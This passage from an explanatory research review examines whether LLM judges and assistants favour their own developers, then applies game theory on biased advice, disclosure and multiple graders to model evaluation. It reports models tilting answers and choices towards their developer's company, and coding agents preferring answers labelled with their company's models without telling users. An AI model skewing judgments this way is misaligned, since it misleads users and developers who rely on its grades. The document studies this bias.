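The reader also objected that the researchers had phrased the question in only three ways. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI was about five times as large for one phrasing as for another. With thousands of answers, the average gap for those three phrasings is very precise, but three are too few to represent all the ways a user might ask. When the reader treated the phrasings as a sample of all those ways, the t-statistic was −2.29, and it would have to be beyond ±4.30 to be significant.

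The research team agreed that 20 phrasings would have been better for measuring this variation. In reply to the main objection, they said that the investment is irrelevant if the question is read literally, although models sometimes read it as a question about the company. Claude's reasoning showed this reading too rarely to explain all of its bias. They added that AGI Tweet and Job Offer are less ambiguous and still show a bias towards Anthropic.

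This reply answers only part of the objection. The other two tests make it harder for a model to misread the question, but mentioning Anthropic could still shift every model's answers. Ruling that out requires comparing how Claude and other models respond to mentions of Anthropic, as Finke and Casper did for news stories. Claude still tilted towards Anthropic in that comparison, but only slightly. So Claude models probably lean towards Anthropic on some questions, but the AI Bubble result adds little evidence for this.

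Each company's results also vary by task. OpenAI's models were the most biased in product recommendations, mildly biased about news stories, and unbiased in AI Bubble and Job Offer. Google's models promoted Google's products but were no more lenient about Google's scandals. A developer therefore can't take a good result on one of these tasks as evidence that its model would grade fairly.

### What happens in grading

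The judges in *Corporate Loyalty* came from the same seven companies as the models they scored, so Finke and Casper also tested whether a judge's scores changed when the story was about its own developer. The estimated changes ranged from −0.005 to +0.016, and none was significant. For five of the seven companies, the intervals rule out a bias above about 0.02, well below xAI's 0.148 in the main experiment.

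The null result is more informative than Finke and Casper's explanation implies. They find it unsurprising because the judges did not know which model had written each answer. But the check compared scores by the company in the story, and the judges' prompt named that company, so the judges could see when their own developer's reputation was at issue.

The judges scored how favourable an answer was to the company, not how good it was, so this still isn't a test of ordinary grading. A judge could correctly recognise that an answer is favourable to its developer and yet overrate its quality when asked to grade it.

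Betley and colleagues had two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.4), pick the best of four answers to each question. Claude Haiku 4.5 had written all four answers, but the file given to the agents attributed them at random to two older Claude models and two older GPT models. An unbiased agent would pick each label 25% of the time.

Claude Code and Codex both picked answers more often when they were labelled with the names of more capable models. On everyday instructions, each also preferred answers labelled with its own company's stronger model to those labelled with the rival's. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked the answer labelled Claude 3 Opus 37% of the time and the one labelled GPT-4o 26% of the time, while Codex showed no preference between the two. The agents may have used the names as a clue to quality, but when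 Betley and colleagues asked them to rate the models' abilities, the ratings did not match these choices. Neither agent mentioned the labels in its messages to the user. Telling the agents to load only the questions and answers removed both agents' bias.

That experiment was about who supposedly wrote an answer, and the answers had nothing to do with the companies. A direct test of developer-interest bias would hide the author and vary the subject. For example, a researcher could write an answer that criticises company A's refund policy, then make a copy that names company B instead. A judge from company A and a group of judges from neither company would score the quality of both versions out of 10.

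| Judge | Criticism of A | Same criticism of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From company A | 6.1 | 6.8 | −0.7 |
| From neither company | 6.6 | 6.8 | −0.2 |

The outside judges mark down criticism of A by 0.2 points, perhaps because A has a better reputation for refunds. A's own judge marks it down by 0.7, so the remaining 0.5 points are a sign of bias. The criticism would have to be equally true of both companies, for example by concerning an invented policy described in the prompt. Otherwise, A's judge might have more information about A and spot a real error. The test should also include praise, since a judge might overrate praise of its developer but not penalise criticism. Telling the judge what its verdict will cause would be a separate experiment.

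A judge's training could also affect its grades when no company is involved. Developers now deliberately train their models' character (their dispositions and values), and a judge built on the same base model as the candidate may share that character and its blind spots. In *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, Garg (2026) compared the scores that judges with different trained characters gave to identical stories. A judge's character shifted its scores, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly.

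A character that makes the judge prefer certain kinds of story can change a ranking even when the judge has no preference for models from its own family. Garg also found that judges were no better at recognising an author's character when the author came from the same model family, so better recognition probably doesn't explain their slight preference for those models.

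## What does the theory of biased advice predict about a biased grader?

A reader who knows that a grader adds 0.5 points to the scores of related models can subtract 0.5 without losing any information. This correction fails if the bonus changes, for example if the grader starts adding a full point because it expects readers to subtract half a point. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out a model of biased expert advice, and economists have studied this kind of problem since.

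In the theory, a sender knows something and a receiver acts on the sender's report. Here the grader is the sender and the reader of the score is the receiver. This mapping is an interpretation, because the economic papers are about people such as stock analysts and managers. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) puts language models in the sender's role, but as advisers, not as graders of other models.

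The developer may fit the sender's role better than the judge does. Even if an LLM judge adds the same bonus whatever readers do, the people who choose the judge, write the rubric and publish the scores can anticipate how readers will react.

### Why exact scores break down

Suppose an answer's quality q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The grader knows q, while the reader knows only the range. After seeing the report, the reader settles on an estimate a. Each side loses more the further a is from its preferred value:

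reader's loss = (a − q)²

grader's loss = (a − q − b)²

The reader does best when the estimate equals the true quality, and the grader does best when the estimate exceeds it by b. Both sides know b. The report is cheap talk, which means that the grader loses nothing by sending it and the reader cannot verify it. The theory applies even to a grader without wishes, as long as its reports are the ones that keep its loss low, for instance because training rewarded such reports.

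Suppose the grader wants the reader to overestimate quality by b = 0.05, and an answer's quality is 0.60. If the reader takes scores at face value, the grader does best to report 0.65. If the reader expects this and subtracts 0.05, the grader does best to report 0.70, and so on. No system that gives each level of quality its own report is stable, because the grader can send the report that the reader will interpret as 0.65.

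### Three grades instead of a scale

Coarse grades can work where exact ones fail, because a grader with only a few grades to choose from can't exaggerate by a small amount. It has to choose between the accurate grade and one that is much too high.

Suppose the grader reports only which interval the quality falls in. The reader's best estimate is then the middle of that interval. Let t₁, t₂ and so on be the cuts between intervals, with t₀ = 0 at the bottom of the scale. For an answer exactly at the cut tᵢ, the grader must be indifferent between the two neighbouring grades, or it would shift the cut. Its preferred estimate, tᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

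tᵢ + b = ½ × [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2]

Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives:

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it, which limits how many can fit. If the lowest interval has length L, the lengths of N intervals add up to N × L + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. L has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) gives the same derivation in a study of how a company's public forecasts affect what its managers report.

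With b = 0.05, the grader can use at most three grades, because three intervals give 0.6, which is below 1, but four give 1.2.

| Grade | Quality | Width | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.067 |
| Middle | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| High | 0.467 to 1 | 0.533 | 0.733 |

For example, suppose an answer's quality is 0.40 and the grader does best if the reader believes it is 0.45. The middle grade, which is accurate, leads the reader to believe 0.300, while the high grade leads the reader to believe 0.733. Because 0.300 is closer to 0.45, the grader gains nothing by exaggerating.

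The names of the grades don't matter. If the grader called them 7, 8 and 9 out of 10, a reader who understood the system would still estimate 0.067 on seeing a 7.

### What the reader still learns

Within an interval of width w, the reader's average squared error is w²/12. Averaging over the whole scale gives:

reader's expected loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is the loss from having N grades of equal width, and the second is the extra loss because the widths are unequal. With b = 0.05 and N = 3, the total is 0.0093 + 0.0067 = 0.0159. With no report, the reader would always guess 0.5 and lose 0.0833. Even with the bias, the three grades therefore remove 81% of that loss.

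The next table shows how this changes with the bias.

| Bias b | Most grades possible | Width of lowest grade | Width of highest grade | Reader's loss, as a share of the loss with no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023 | 0.263 | 4% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133 | 0.533 | 19% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 37% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 73% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

At a bias of 0.20, the grader's reports can show only whether an answer is in the worst tenth. At 0.25 or higher, the grader would give even the worst answers the higher of two grades, so the developer learns nothing from its reports.

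The reader's estimates always match the true quality on average. In the example with three grades, both average 0.5. The grader gains nothing from its bias and, like the reader, is worse off because information is lost. Its expected loss is 0.0159 + b² = 0.0184, compared with 0.0025 if the reader could learn the exact quality. The grader would therefore benefit from a way to commit in advance to giving exact scores.

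These figures are the best case, because the same game has other stable outcomes with fewer grades. In one, called babbling, readers ignore the scores, so the grader has no reason to make them informative, and readers are then right to ignore them. Jain and Roy argue that the outcome with the most grades is the natural one to expect, since both sides prefer it, but they acknowledge babbling is always possible.

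The exact widths also depend on the assumptions of uniform quality and squared losses. Crawford and Sobel proved the general result, that the sender in effect reports only an interval. They also showed, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are closer. (Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such interval outcomes exist and repaired it, but the theorem stands.)

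### Poor answers are easier to tell apart than good ones

Because the intervals widen towards the top, a grader with an upward bias distinguishes among poor answers better than among good ones. With b = 0.05, answers of quality 0.05 and 0.25 get different grades, while answers of quality 0.50 and 0.95 get the same one. A low grade is also believable, because a grader with an upward bias has little reason to give one falsely.

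If a judge marks rivals down, b is negative and the pattern reverses. The judge would distinguish more finely among a rival's good answers than among its poor ones, and its praise of the rival would be more informative than its criticism.

If real judges behave this way, it is a problem for developers, who mostly need to compare strong candidates. But scores that bunch together at the top don't alone show that a grader is strategic, because an easy test or a generous rubric produces the same bunching. A better check would measure how often a judge correctly orders pairs of answers of known quality, both near the bottom of the scale and near the top. The theory predicts that accuracy falls more towards the top for related candidates than for unrelated ones.

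The number of useful grades depends as much on the range of quality as on the bias. If the reader already knows that every answer lies within a range of width R, the interval widths must add up to R instead of 1, so N grades need 2N(N − 1)b to be below R. If all the answers lie between 0.8 and 1, two grades need 4b to be below 0.2. With b = 0.05, 4b is exactly 0.2, so there are no useful grades, although the same bias allows three on the full scale. A judge that can sort terrible answers from excellent ones may therefore be useless for choosing between two versions of a good model.

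A judge that is biased only towards its relatives can also misrank them against rivals. Suppose its scores for a rival are exact and the rival gets 0.70, while its relative gets the high grade from the example above. The reader estimates the relative's quality at 0.733 and ranks it first. But the relative's true quality could be anywhere from 0.467 to 1, so there is a 44% chance that it is worse than the rival. This assumes that the judge is biased only towards making the reader's estimate slightly too high. If it were biased only towards making its relative win, it would give the relative the top grade at any quality, and the reader would learn nothing from that grade.

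### When the reader does not know whether the grader is biased

The analysis so far assumes that the reader knows b exactly. But readers of a model's evaluation usually don't know how biased the judge is, or whether it is biased at all.

*An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) studies financial analysts whose motives investors can't see. Some analysts want investors to have accurate information, while others have a reason to push a share. Any uncertainty about which kind an analyst is makes it impossible for the analyst to reveal all their information. An honest analyst can credibly report bad news under certain conditions, but can never credibly report good news.

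An invented example shows why. Half of all answers are good and half are poor. An unbiased judge reports the truth, a biased one always says "good", and the reader believes that 30% of judges are biased. A report of "poor" is always correct, because only an unbiased judge would give it. Reports of "good" cover all the good answers (50% of the total) and the poor answers seen by biased judges (another 15%), so the chance that an answer reported as "good" is good is 50/65, or 77%.

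The doubt harms the unbiased judge too, since its praise also counts for only 77%. A developer with a fair judge would have the same trouble convincing readers that its new model is good. The judge's criticism of the model would be more convincing than its praise.

Morgan and Stocken also found that categories like brokers' "buy" and "hold" arise as a stable outcome in their model. Some evidence from real analysts fits the prediction about good news. Hefei Wang, a finance researcher, found that analysts with ties to the company they covered differed from other analysts only in their use of the "Strong Buy" category. This suggests that the conflict of interest mainly affects the highest ratings, though it doesn't show that the theory's mechanism caused the difference.

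### When some readers believe every score

In the basic theory, readers correct for the bias, so nobody is deceived. This makes it hard to explain why analysts give overoptimistic ratings and universities inflate grades. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) explains both by assuming that some readers take reports literally.

In their simplest version, the sender addresses many readers at once and cares about their average response. A share s of the readers are credulous, and the rest understand the sender's incentives. If quality has no upper limit, there is a stable outcome in which:

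report = quality + b/s

Suppose b is 0.05 and a quarter of readers are credulous. The grader then adds 0.20 to every score, so an answer of quality 0.60 gets 0.80. Credulous readers believe 0.80. The others subtract 0.20 and correctly conclude 0.60. The average estimate is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.65, which is what the grader prefers, so it has no reason to inflate further.

The grades are no longer coarse, and sceptical readers learn the exact quality. The inflation harms only the credulous readers. It grows as credulous readers become rarer, because the grader has to mislead each of them more to move the average. If only 10% were credulous, the grader would inflate grades by 0.50.

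Exaggeration can also be penalised, directly or through the risk of exposure. Kartik and colleagues work through a case in which the penalty is k times the square of the exaggeration. The worst answer then gets an accurate score, and as quality rises, the exaggeration grows towards b/k. With b = 0.05 and k = 0.5, it approaches 0.10. Sceptical readers can again work out the true quality from the score. For a developer, the chance that outsiders will check its scores against gold judgments might act as this kind of penalty.

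Both results depend on a scale with no top, but real scores usually have one. Kartik and colleagues note that when quality has an upper limit, one possible outcome reveals quality fully only up to a threshold below that limit. A reader could then still recover the differences between mediocre answers, but many of the best answers would share the top mark because their inflated scores could go no higher. The basic theory also predicts that good answers are the hardest to tell apart, but for a different reason.

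Credulous readers also change a company's incentive to remove its conflict of interest. In the basic theory, a biased sender conveys less information and gains nothing from the bias, so a bank would have its own reasons to separate its analysts from its dealmakers. If some investors are credulous, the bank profits from misleading them and may keep the two together. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible argument for requiring the separation. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that lets the team launching a model also control its grading, if enough customers take the published scores literally.

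### What people do in the laboratory

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) tested the theory on people. One participant, the sender, saw a number drawn at random from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and could name any one or more of these numbers in a message to the receiver. The receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most when the action matched the true number, and the sender earned most when the action exceeded it by d.

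Cai and Wang used four values of d. The table shows the most informative outcome that the theory allows for each.

| d | What the sender can convey | Predicted correlation between true number and action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The exact number | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | Whether it is 1 or 3, or else 5, 7 or 9 | 0.87 |
| 2 | Whether it is 1 | 0.71 |
| 4 | Nothing | 0 |

As predicted, less information got through as d increased, and average earnings were very close to what the theory predicted. But the senders conveyed more information than the theory allows, and the receivers relied on the messages more than they should have. This overcommunication, as Cai and Wang call it, persisted when they changed the payoffs, restricted the messages or gave the senders imperfect information, and it showed no clear decline over 31 rounds.

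The clearest case is d = 4, where the theory predicts that messages carry no information. When the message was 5, the true number was 1 in 44% of cases, 3 in 16%, 5 in 29%, 7 in 6% and 9 in 5%, for an average of 3.25. The message therefore carried some information, since a receiver who ignored it would have guessed 5. A receiver who took it literally would also have guessed 5, which was too high in 60% of cases.

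That pattern looks like the result of mixing different types of people. Some senders told the truth, and others named the action they wanted, reporting 5 when the true number was 1. Some receivers believed what they were told, and others subtracted the bias. Cai and Wang could assign about 75% of participants to one of these types or to a more sophisticated version. The mixture also explains why average earnings were close to the theory's prediction, because some random pairings earned more than predicted and others less, and the differences largely cancelled out. A model in which people make errors when choosing their best option also fitted the data fairly well, so the experiment doesn't settle the cause.

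Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar overcommunication among Taiwanese participants. People may overcommunicate because they dislike lying. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, tested this explanation against the alternative that people differ in how far ahead they reason. In strategic situations, the vast majority of truthful messages were also the sender's best response to what they expected the receiver to do. This suggests that many people tell the truth because they think it will serve them, so their honesty is less dependable if their expectations change.

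The limits in the basic theory are therefore probably too pessimistic for human senders. A reader who knows how much a developer usually exaggerates can learn more from its scores than three grades could convey. The same may not be true of LLM judges, because their scores come from training and prompts, while people in the laboratory were guessing about another player.

### Disclosing a conflict of interest

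One remedy is to tell readers about the bias, for example with a note that the developer's own model did the grading. If the grader simply adds a fixed bonus to its scores, this can only help, because readers can subtract the bonus or ignore the note. The effect is harder to predict when the grader is strategic, because it may report differently once readers know about its conflict of interest.

*When mandatory disclosure hurts* (Li and Madarász, 2008) compares advice from experts who must reveal their bias with advice from experts who need not. In many of the cases studied, both the experts and the people they advised were better off without disclosure. Hiding the bias lets the more biased experts communicate more precisely, and it can do the same for the less biased ones if experts may be biased in opposite directions.

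An invented example shows how this can happen. A score is equally likely to come from either of two judges. One belongs to the candidate's developer and has a bias of +0.3, and the other belongs to a competitor and has a bias of −0.3. If the reader knows which judge gave the score, neither judge's score conveys any information, because both biases are beyond the limit of 0.25. The reader then guesses 0.5 every time and loses 0.0833 on average.

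If the reader isn't told which judge gave the score, and the score can only be "high" or "low", there is a stable outcome in which the reader estimates quality at 0.66 after "high" and 0.34 after "low". The midpoint of these estimates is 0.5, so the developer's judge gives a "high" score whenever q + 0.3 is above 0.5, which means any quality above 0.2. The competitor's judge gives a "high" score only for quality above 0.8. A "high" score is therefore weak evidence of quality from the developer's judge and strong evidence from the competitor's. The reader treats it as moderate evidence, and the reader's expected loss falls to 0.058. Both judges also have a lower loss than under disclosure.

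Disclosing which scores came from the developer's judge would destroy this outcome. Readers would estimate a quality of about 0.1 for any answer that judge scored "low". The judge would then give that score only to the very worst answers, and readers would lower their estimate further. Soon the judge would never give a "low".

This example depends on large and opposite biases, and Li and Madarász do not claim that disclosure always hurts. If a judge has no bias and can prove it, disclosure allows exact scores. Morgan and Stocken found that any doubt about the adviser's incentives makes exact scores impossible.

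A different problem appears when a sender can stay silent but cannot lie, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes as the other main branch of the theory, alongside cheap talk. A benchmark result that anyone can rerun is closer to this case than a judge's opinion is. *Mandatory disclosure of conflicts of interest* (2022) considers an expert who may stay silent because the news is bad or because they know nothing. If the reader knows the expert has an upward bias, they take silence as a sign of bad news and lower their estimate, which is a mistake when the expert had nothing to report. The paper finds that requiring experts to disclose conflicts of interest hurts the reader when the bias is small. By analogy, customers who knew that a developer liked to publish flattering results might assume the worst about a missing one, even if the developer had never run the test.

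Disclosure can also change how human advisers behave. In a dissertation on organizational behavior, Cain argues that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect their audience to discount the advice, and may feel that exaggerating is acceptable because they have given a warning. The audience can then end up worse off than without the warning if it doesn't discount the advice enough. This sense of permission is a matter of human psychology, so it could affect the staff who choose and present a developer's scores, but there is no particular reason to expect it in an LLM judge. Telling readers who did the grading is therefore safest when the people who publish the scores cannot adjust them in response.

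## Can the choice of graders restore the lost information?

A strategic grader's reports are coarse because the grader anticipates the reader's corrections. The reader could change the grader's incentive to exaggerate by promising not to correct the scores, consulting a second grader, or relying only on evidence that anyone can check. But the developer often chooses the test and the grader, and can choose ones that favour it.

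### Accepting the score as it is

Suppose the reader promises to use whatever number the grader reports. The grader then reports its preferred estimate, q + b, so the reader's estimate is always too high by b and the loss is b². With b = 0.05, the loss is 0.0025, compared with 0.0159 when the reader interprets three coarse grades.

Economists call this delegation. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) showed that a decision-maker does better to delegate to an informed agent than to interpret the agent's advice, as long as their interests do not conflict too much relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. In the example, delegation is better until b reaches about 0.29. Beyond that point, the reader would do better to ignore the grader and guess 0.5.

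Jain and Roy note that capping the expert's discretion handles small conflicts well, and in this example the best cap is 1 − b. With b = 0.05, the reader accepts every score up to 0.95 and treats anything higher as 0.95. The cap affects answers of quality above 0.90. Their average quality is 0.95, so the reader's estimate for them is right on average. The reader's loss falls to b² − 4b³/3.

| Bias b | Loss from interpreting grades | Loss from accepting every score | Loss with the cap |
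|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 |
| 0.20 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
| 0.30 | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

Dessein found that keeping a veto, such as the right to throw out a suspicious score, typically leaves the decision-maker worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. But *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* identifies a range of conflicts in which delegation does worse than advice passed through an intermediary with the opposite bias.

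The promise is hard to keep because a reader who sees 0.65 knows that the true quality is 0.60 and would rather use 0.60. If the grader compensates for that correction, the exaggeration starts again. Software can make the promise credible, for example when a training script uses the grader's unadjusted score as the reward.

Delegation also doesn't prevent misranking when only related models get the bonus. For example, a related model that should score 0.68 gets 0.73 and ranks above an unrelated model accurately scored at 0.70. The average error is small, but a developer comparing its model with a competitor's still gets the wrong ranking.

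### A second opinion

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) studies a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn, the second of whom hears what the first said. The decision-maker never learns everything they know. Consulting a second expert always helps if the two are biased in opposite directions, but adds nothing if they are biased in the same direction.

A second grader with the same bias adds no information. Suppose an answer's quality is 0.60, both graders do best if the reader believes 0.65, and the reader plans to believe the lower of their two scores. The first grader reports 0.65. The second could lower the reader's estimate to 0.60, but it also does better at 0.65, so it reports 0.65 too.

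Asking the graders separately seems to solve this, but the solution is fragile. If one grader reports 0.60, the other gains nothing by reporting a higher score, because the reader uses the lower one. Both might as well report the truth. Battaglini (1999), in an early draft of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed that this truthful outcome breaks down if there is even a tiny chance that a grader makes a mistake. It is also vulnerable to collusion, since neither grader loses anything if both report 0.65. Two graders from the same model line might do this without communicating, because they produce similar outputs.

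Opposite biases help even when the graders can only pass or fail an answer, as in this invented example, where the developer's own judge has a bias of +0.05 and a competitor's judge has a bias of −0.05.

| Quality | Developer's judge | Competitor's judge | Reader's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.267 | Fail | Fail | 0.133 |
| 0.267 to 0.733 | Pass | Fail | 0.500 |
| 0.733 to 1 | Pass | Pass | 0.867 |

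This arrangement is stable because neither judge gains by moving its cut. At the lower cut, the developer's judge is best served by an estimate of 0.267 + 0.05 = 0.317, which is exactly halfway between 0.133 and 0.500. The same reasoning applies to the competitor's judge at the upper cut. The reader can believe criticism from the developer's judge and praise from the competitor's. The reader's loss is 0.0116, compared with 0.0159 from one judge with three grades and 0.0233 from one judge that can only pass or fail.

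In theory, two graders with opposing biases can even reveal the exact quality if the scale is wide enough relative to those biases. But this requires the reader to draw rather arbitrary conclusions whenever the graders disagree, and Battaglini's draft shows that small mistakes undermine this outcome too, at least when the biases are large. LLM judges often disagree, so exact scores are unrealistic here.

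Krishna and Morgan assume that each expert knows everything. If graders share a bias but each knows only part of the answer, the reader can gain from having several. *Divide and Confer* (Best, Quigley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two senders. A project's value is the sum of two components, each equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, and each sender sees one component. Both senders want the project accepted whatever they see. A single sender that knew both components would be useless, because it would always give the report most likely to win acceptance.

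With two senders, the receiver can follow this rule:

- reject the project if the reported sum is negative
- accept it if the sum is 0
- accept it only a third of the time if the sum is 1 or 2

A sender that exaggerates now risks making the total look too good, so honest reporting becomes the senders' best choice. The receiver's expected payoff rises from 0 to 4/27, or about 0.15, compared with 0.44 for a fully informed receiver. Best and colleagues show that with a very large number of senders, punishing excessive agreement is still the best policy, and the receiver still falls short of the ideal. The policy also requires the receiver to turn down most of the best projects, and a developer seems very unlikely to shelve a model because its graders rated it too highly.

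### Accuracy from one judge, clarity from another

The result changes when quality has more than one dimension, since an answer can be accurate but unclear, or the reverse. The published version of *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Battaglini, 2002) shows that two senders can then generally reveal everything, however large their biases are, unless those biases lie along the same line. This happens, for instance, when both graders overrate accuracy and clarity in the same proportion.

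In the easiest case, judge A is fair about accuracy but overrates clarity, and judge B is fair about clarity but overrates accuracy. The reader takes the accuracy score from A and the clarity score from B, so neither judge can gain by distorting the score the reader takes from it.

The method also works when no judge is fair on the dimension it reports. Suppose judge A does best if the reader overestimates both accuracy and clarity by 0.1, and judge B does best if the reader overestimates only clarity by 0.1. The reader asks A for the clarity score and B for the sum of accuracy and clarity, then subtracts A's score from B's to get accuracy. If A inflates clarity, the accuracy estimate falls by the same amount, and A loses more on accuracy than it gains on clarity. If B inflates the sum, only the accuracy estimate rises, which leaves B worse off because it does best when that estimate is correct.

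The reader needs to know the direction of each grader's bias, but not its size. The result still holds if there are small mistakes, and with squared losses it also holds if the graders secretly collude.

Real scores have a top and a bottom, so the judges' reports can be inconsistent. If A reports a clarity of 0.2 and B reports a sum of 1.9, accuracy would have to be 1.7 on a scale that ends at 1. The reader must then decide what to believe, and that decision affects what the judges gain by misreporting. *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces* (Ambrus and Takahashi, 2008) shows that full revelation is still possible on a limited scale when the biases are small relative to the scale, but fails when they are large and point in sufficiently different directions.

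The exception that Battaglini allows for is probably the more basic obstacle for LLM judges. If all the available judges overrate the same features of a text, their biases point the same way, and no way of dividing the questions among them will help.

### Competing AI advisers

Favouritism towards one's own developer is more promising here, because each developer's model leans towards a different company. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines when a user with several misaligned AI advisers can do as well as with one that shares the user's goals exactly. In its example, a doctor consults medical models that each favour the drugs of the company that sponsors them. The models' biases cancel out on average if every drug company takes part.

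The general condition is that some weighted sum of the advisers' goals comes close to the user's:

user's utility ≈ w₁ × (adviser 1's utility) + w₂ × (adviser 2's utility) + … + a constant

The weights cannot be negative, and the approximation has to hold for every action and every state of the world. Suppose three developers' models advise a customer on which developer's product to buy, and each model adds 0.3 to the value of its own developer's product. The average of the three adds 0.1 to every product, so it ranks the products as the customer would. If a fourth product comes from a company with no adviser, it gets no bonus, so the average undervalues it by 0.1 relative to the others.

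Competition helps because the user's utility is a weighted sum of the advisers' utilities. If the user gets a worse outcome than a perfectly aligned adviser would have produced, at least one of the actual advisers is also worse off than it would have been, and it can gain by telling the user more. Collina and colleagues prove that the user therefore does as well in every equilibrium as with a perfectly aligned adviser, provided that such an adviser could have led the user to the best action. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026) examines the case of a single misaligned adviser, which faces no such competition.

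Unlike in cheap talk, each provider commits in advance to how its model will behave, and the user knows what that behaviour is. Fixing a model's weights before release provides something like this commitment, but it is harder for the user to learn how the model will behave. In another version of the game, the user tests all the advisers and relies on the best one, which gives a near-optimal result under weaker assumptions. But someone choosing a grader this way would already need gold judgments to find out which was best.

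Collina and colleagues also tested whether mixtures of models come closer to human values than single models do. In one experiment, an LLM with a hand-written prompt stood in for the human and rated 1,000 ethical scenarios. Up to 100 "AI personas", made by rephrasing that prompt, rated the same scenarios. The best mixture of personas matched the "human" substantially better than the best single persona. The best mixture can't do worse than the best persona, because it could put all its weight on that persona, so only the size of the gain is informative.

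Rephrasing a prompt mostly produces errors in different directions, which cancel easily when averaged. Matching answers to real opinion surveys is a harder test, and a mixture of LLMs also approximated individual people's opinions better than any single LLM did. Neither experiment involved grading, and averaging models with positive weights cannot remove an error that they all make in the same direction.

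### Evidence that anyone can check

Bias matters much less when a developer can hide a result but can't falsify it. Suppose a developer knows its model's quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and can either publish a verifiable test result or say nothing. If readers assume that silent developers have models of average quality, 0.5, every developer with a better model will publish. The remaining silent developers' models then average 0.25, so those with models above 0.25 publish too. This continues until only a developer with the worst possible model gains nothing by publishing, and readers can infer every model's quality. Economists call this unravelling, and the standard references are Grossman (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

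Unravelling fails when a developer might have an innocent reason for not publishing a result. If there is a 20% chance that the developer never ran the test, for instance, the process stops at 0.31. Developers with lower results don't publish them, and 0.31 is also the average quality that readers should expect from a developer that publishes nothing. Unravelling can also fail if publishing has a drawback, such as the risk of revealing test questions, or if readers don't notice that a result is missing.

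Outsiders can only partly verify a score from an LLM judge. If a developer publishes the answers, the prompt and the name of the judge, anyone with access to that judge can repeat the grading. This confirms that the judge gave the score, but not that the score is correct.

*Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, by Kartik, Lee and Suen, considers experts who must spend resources to find evidence and can then conceal it. Each expert searches less when others are searching, so a decision-maker may do better with one biased expert than with two, even two with opposing biases. This is an objection to using more graders, though it applies better to human auditors who spend weeks looking for flaws than to LLM judges, which cost little to run.

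### When the developer designs the test

A developer that reports every result truthfully can still choose a lenient test. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) analyses this kind of choice when the sender commits to a test in advance and the receiver knows how it works.

Suppose 30% of models are good, and a reader approves a model only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. The developer wants approval whatever the model's quality. Without a test, the reader never approves a model.

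| Test | Good models that pass | Bad models that pass | Chance that a passing model is good | Models approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Lenient | 100% | 43% | 50% | 60% |
| Everyone passes | 100% | 100% | 30% | 0% |

The developer's best choice is the lenient test. Out of 100 models, it passes all 30 good ones and 30 of the 70 bad ones, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being good and the reader approves it. If the test were more lenient, that chance would fall below 50% and the reader would approve no models.

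The lenient test doubles the approvals but leaves the reader no better off than with no test, even though the developer has hidden nothing. If approving a good model gains the reader one point and approving a bad one loses one, the exact test gains 30 points per 100 models, while the lenient test gains 30 and loses 30.

A reader who can commit to a stricter standard does better. If the reader requires a 75% chance that the model is good, the developer can pass only 10 bad models along with the 30 good ones, and the reader gains 20 points. But the reader must then reject a model that is 60% likely to be good, even when approving it looks worthwhile.

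A developer using an LLM judge could create this leniency through the rubric or the choice of judge, for example by picking one that tends to miss the mistakes of related models. The calculation assumes that readers know how often bad models pass, but they usually don't. They may also not know how many tests the developer tried.

### Publishing the best of several scores

Suppose a developer sends its model to three graders and publishes only the highest score. None of the graders is biased, but their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. The published score will be about 1.7 points too high on average.

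| Graders tried | Average inflation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 1.7 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |

The harm comes from not knowing how many graders the developer tried. A reader who thinks there was only one will believe the inflated score, but a reader who knows there were three can subtract 1.7 points. The remaining error then has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, compared with 2 for a single grader. Averaging all three scores would reduce it to 1.2.

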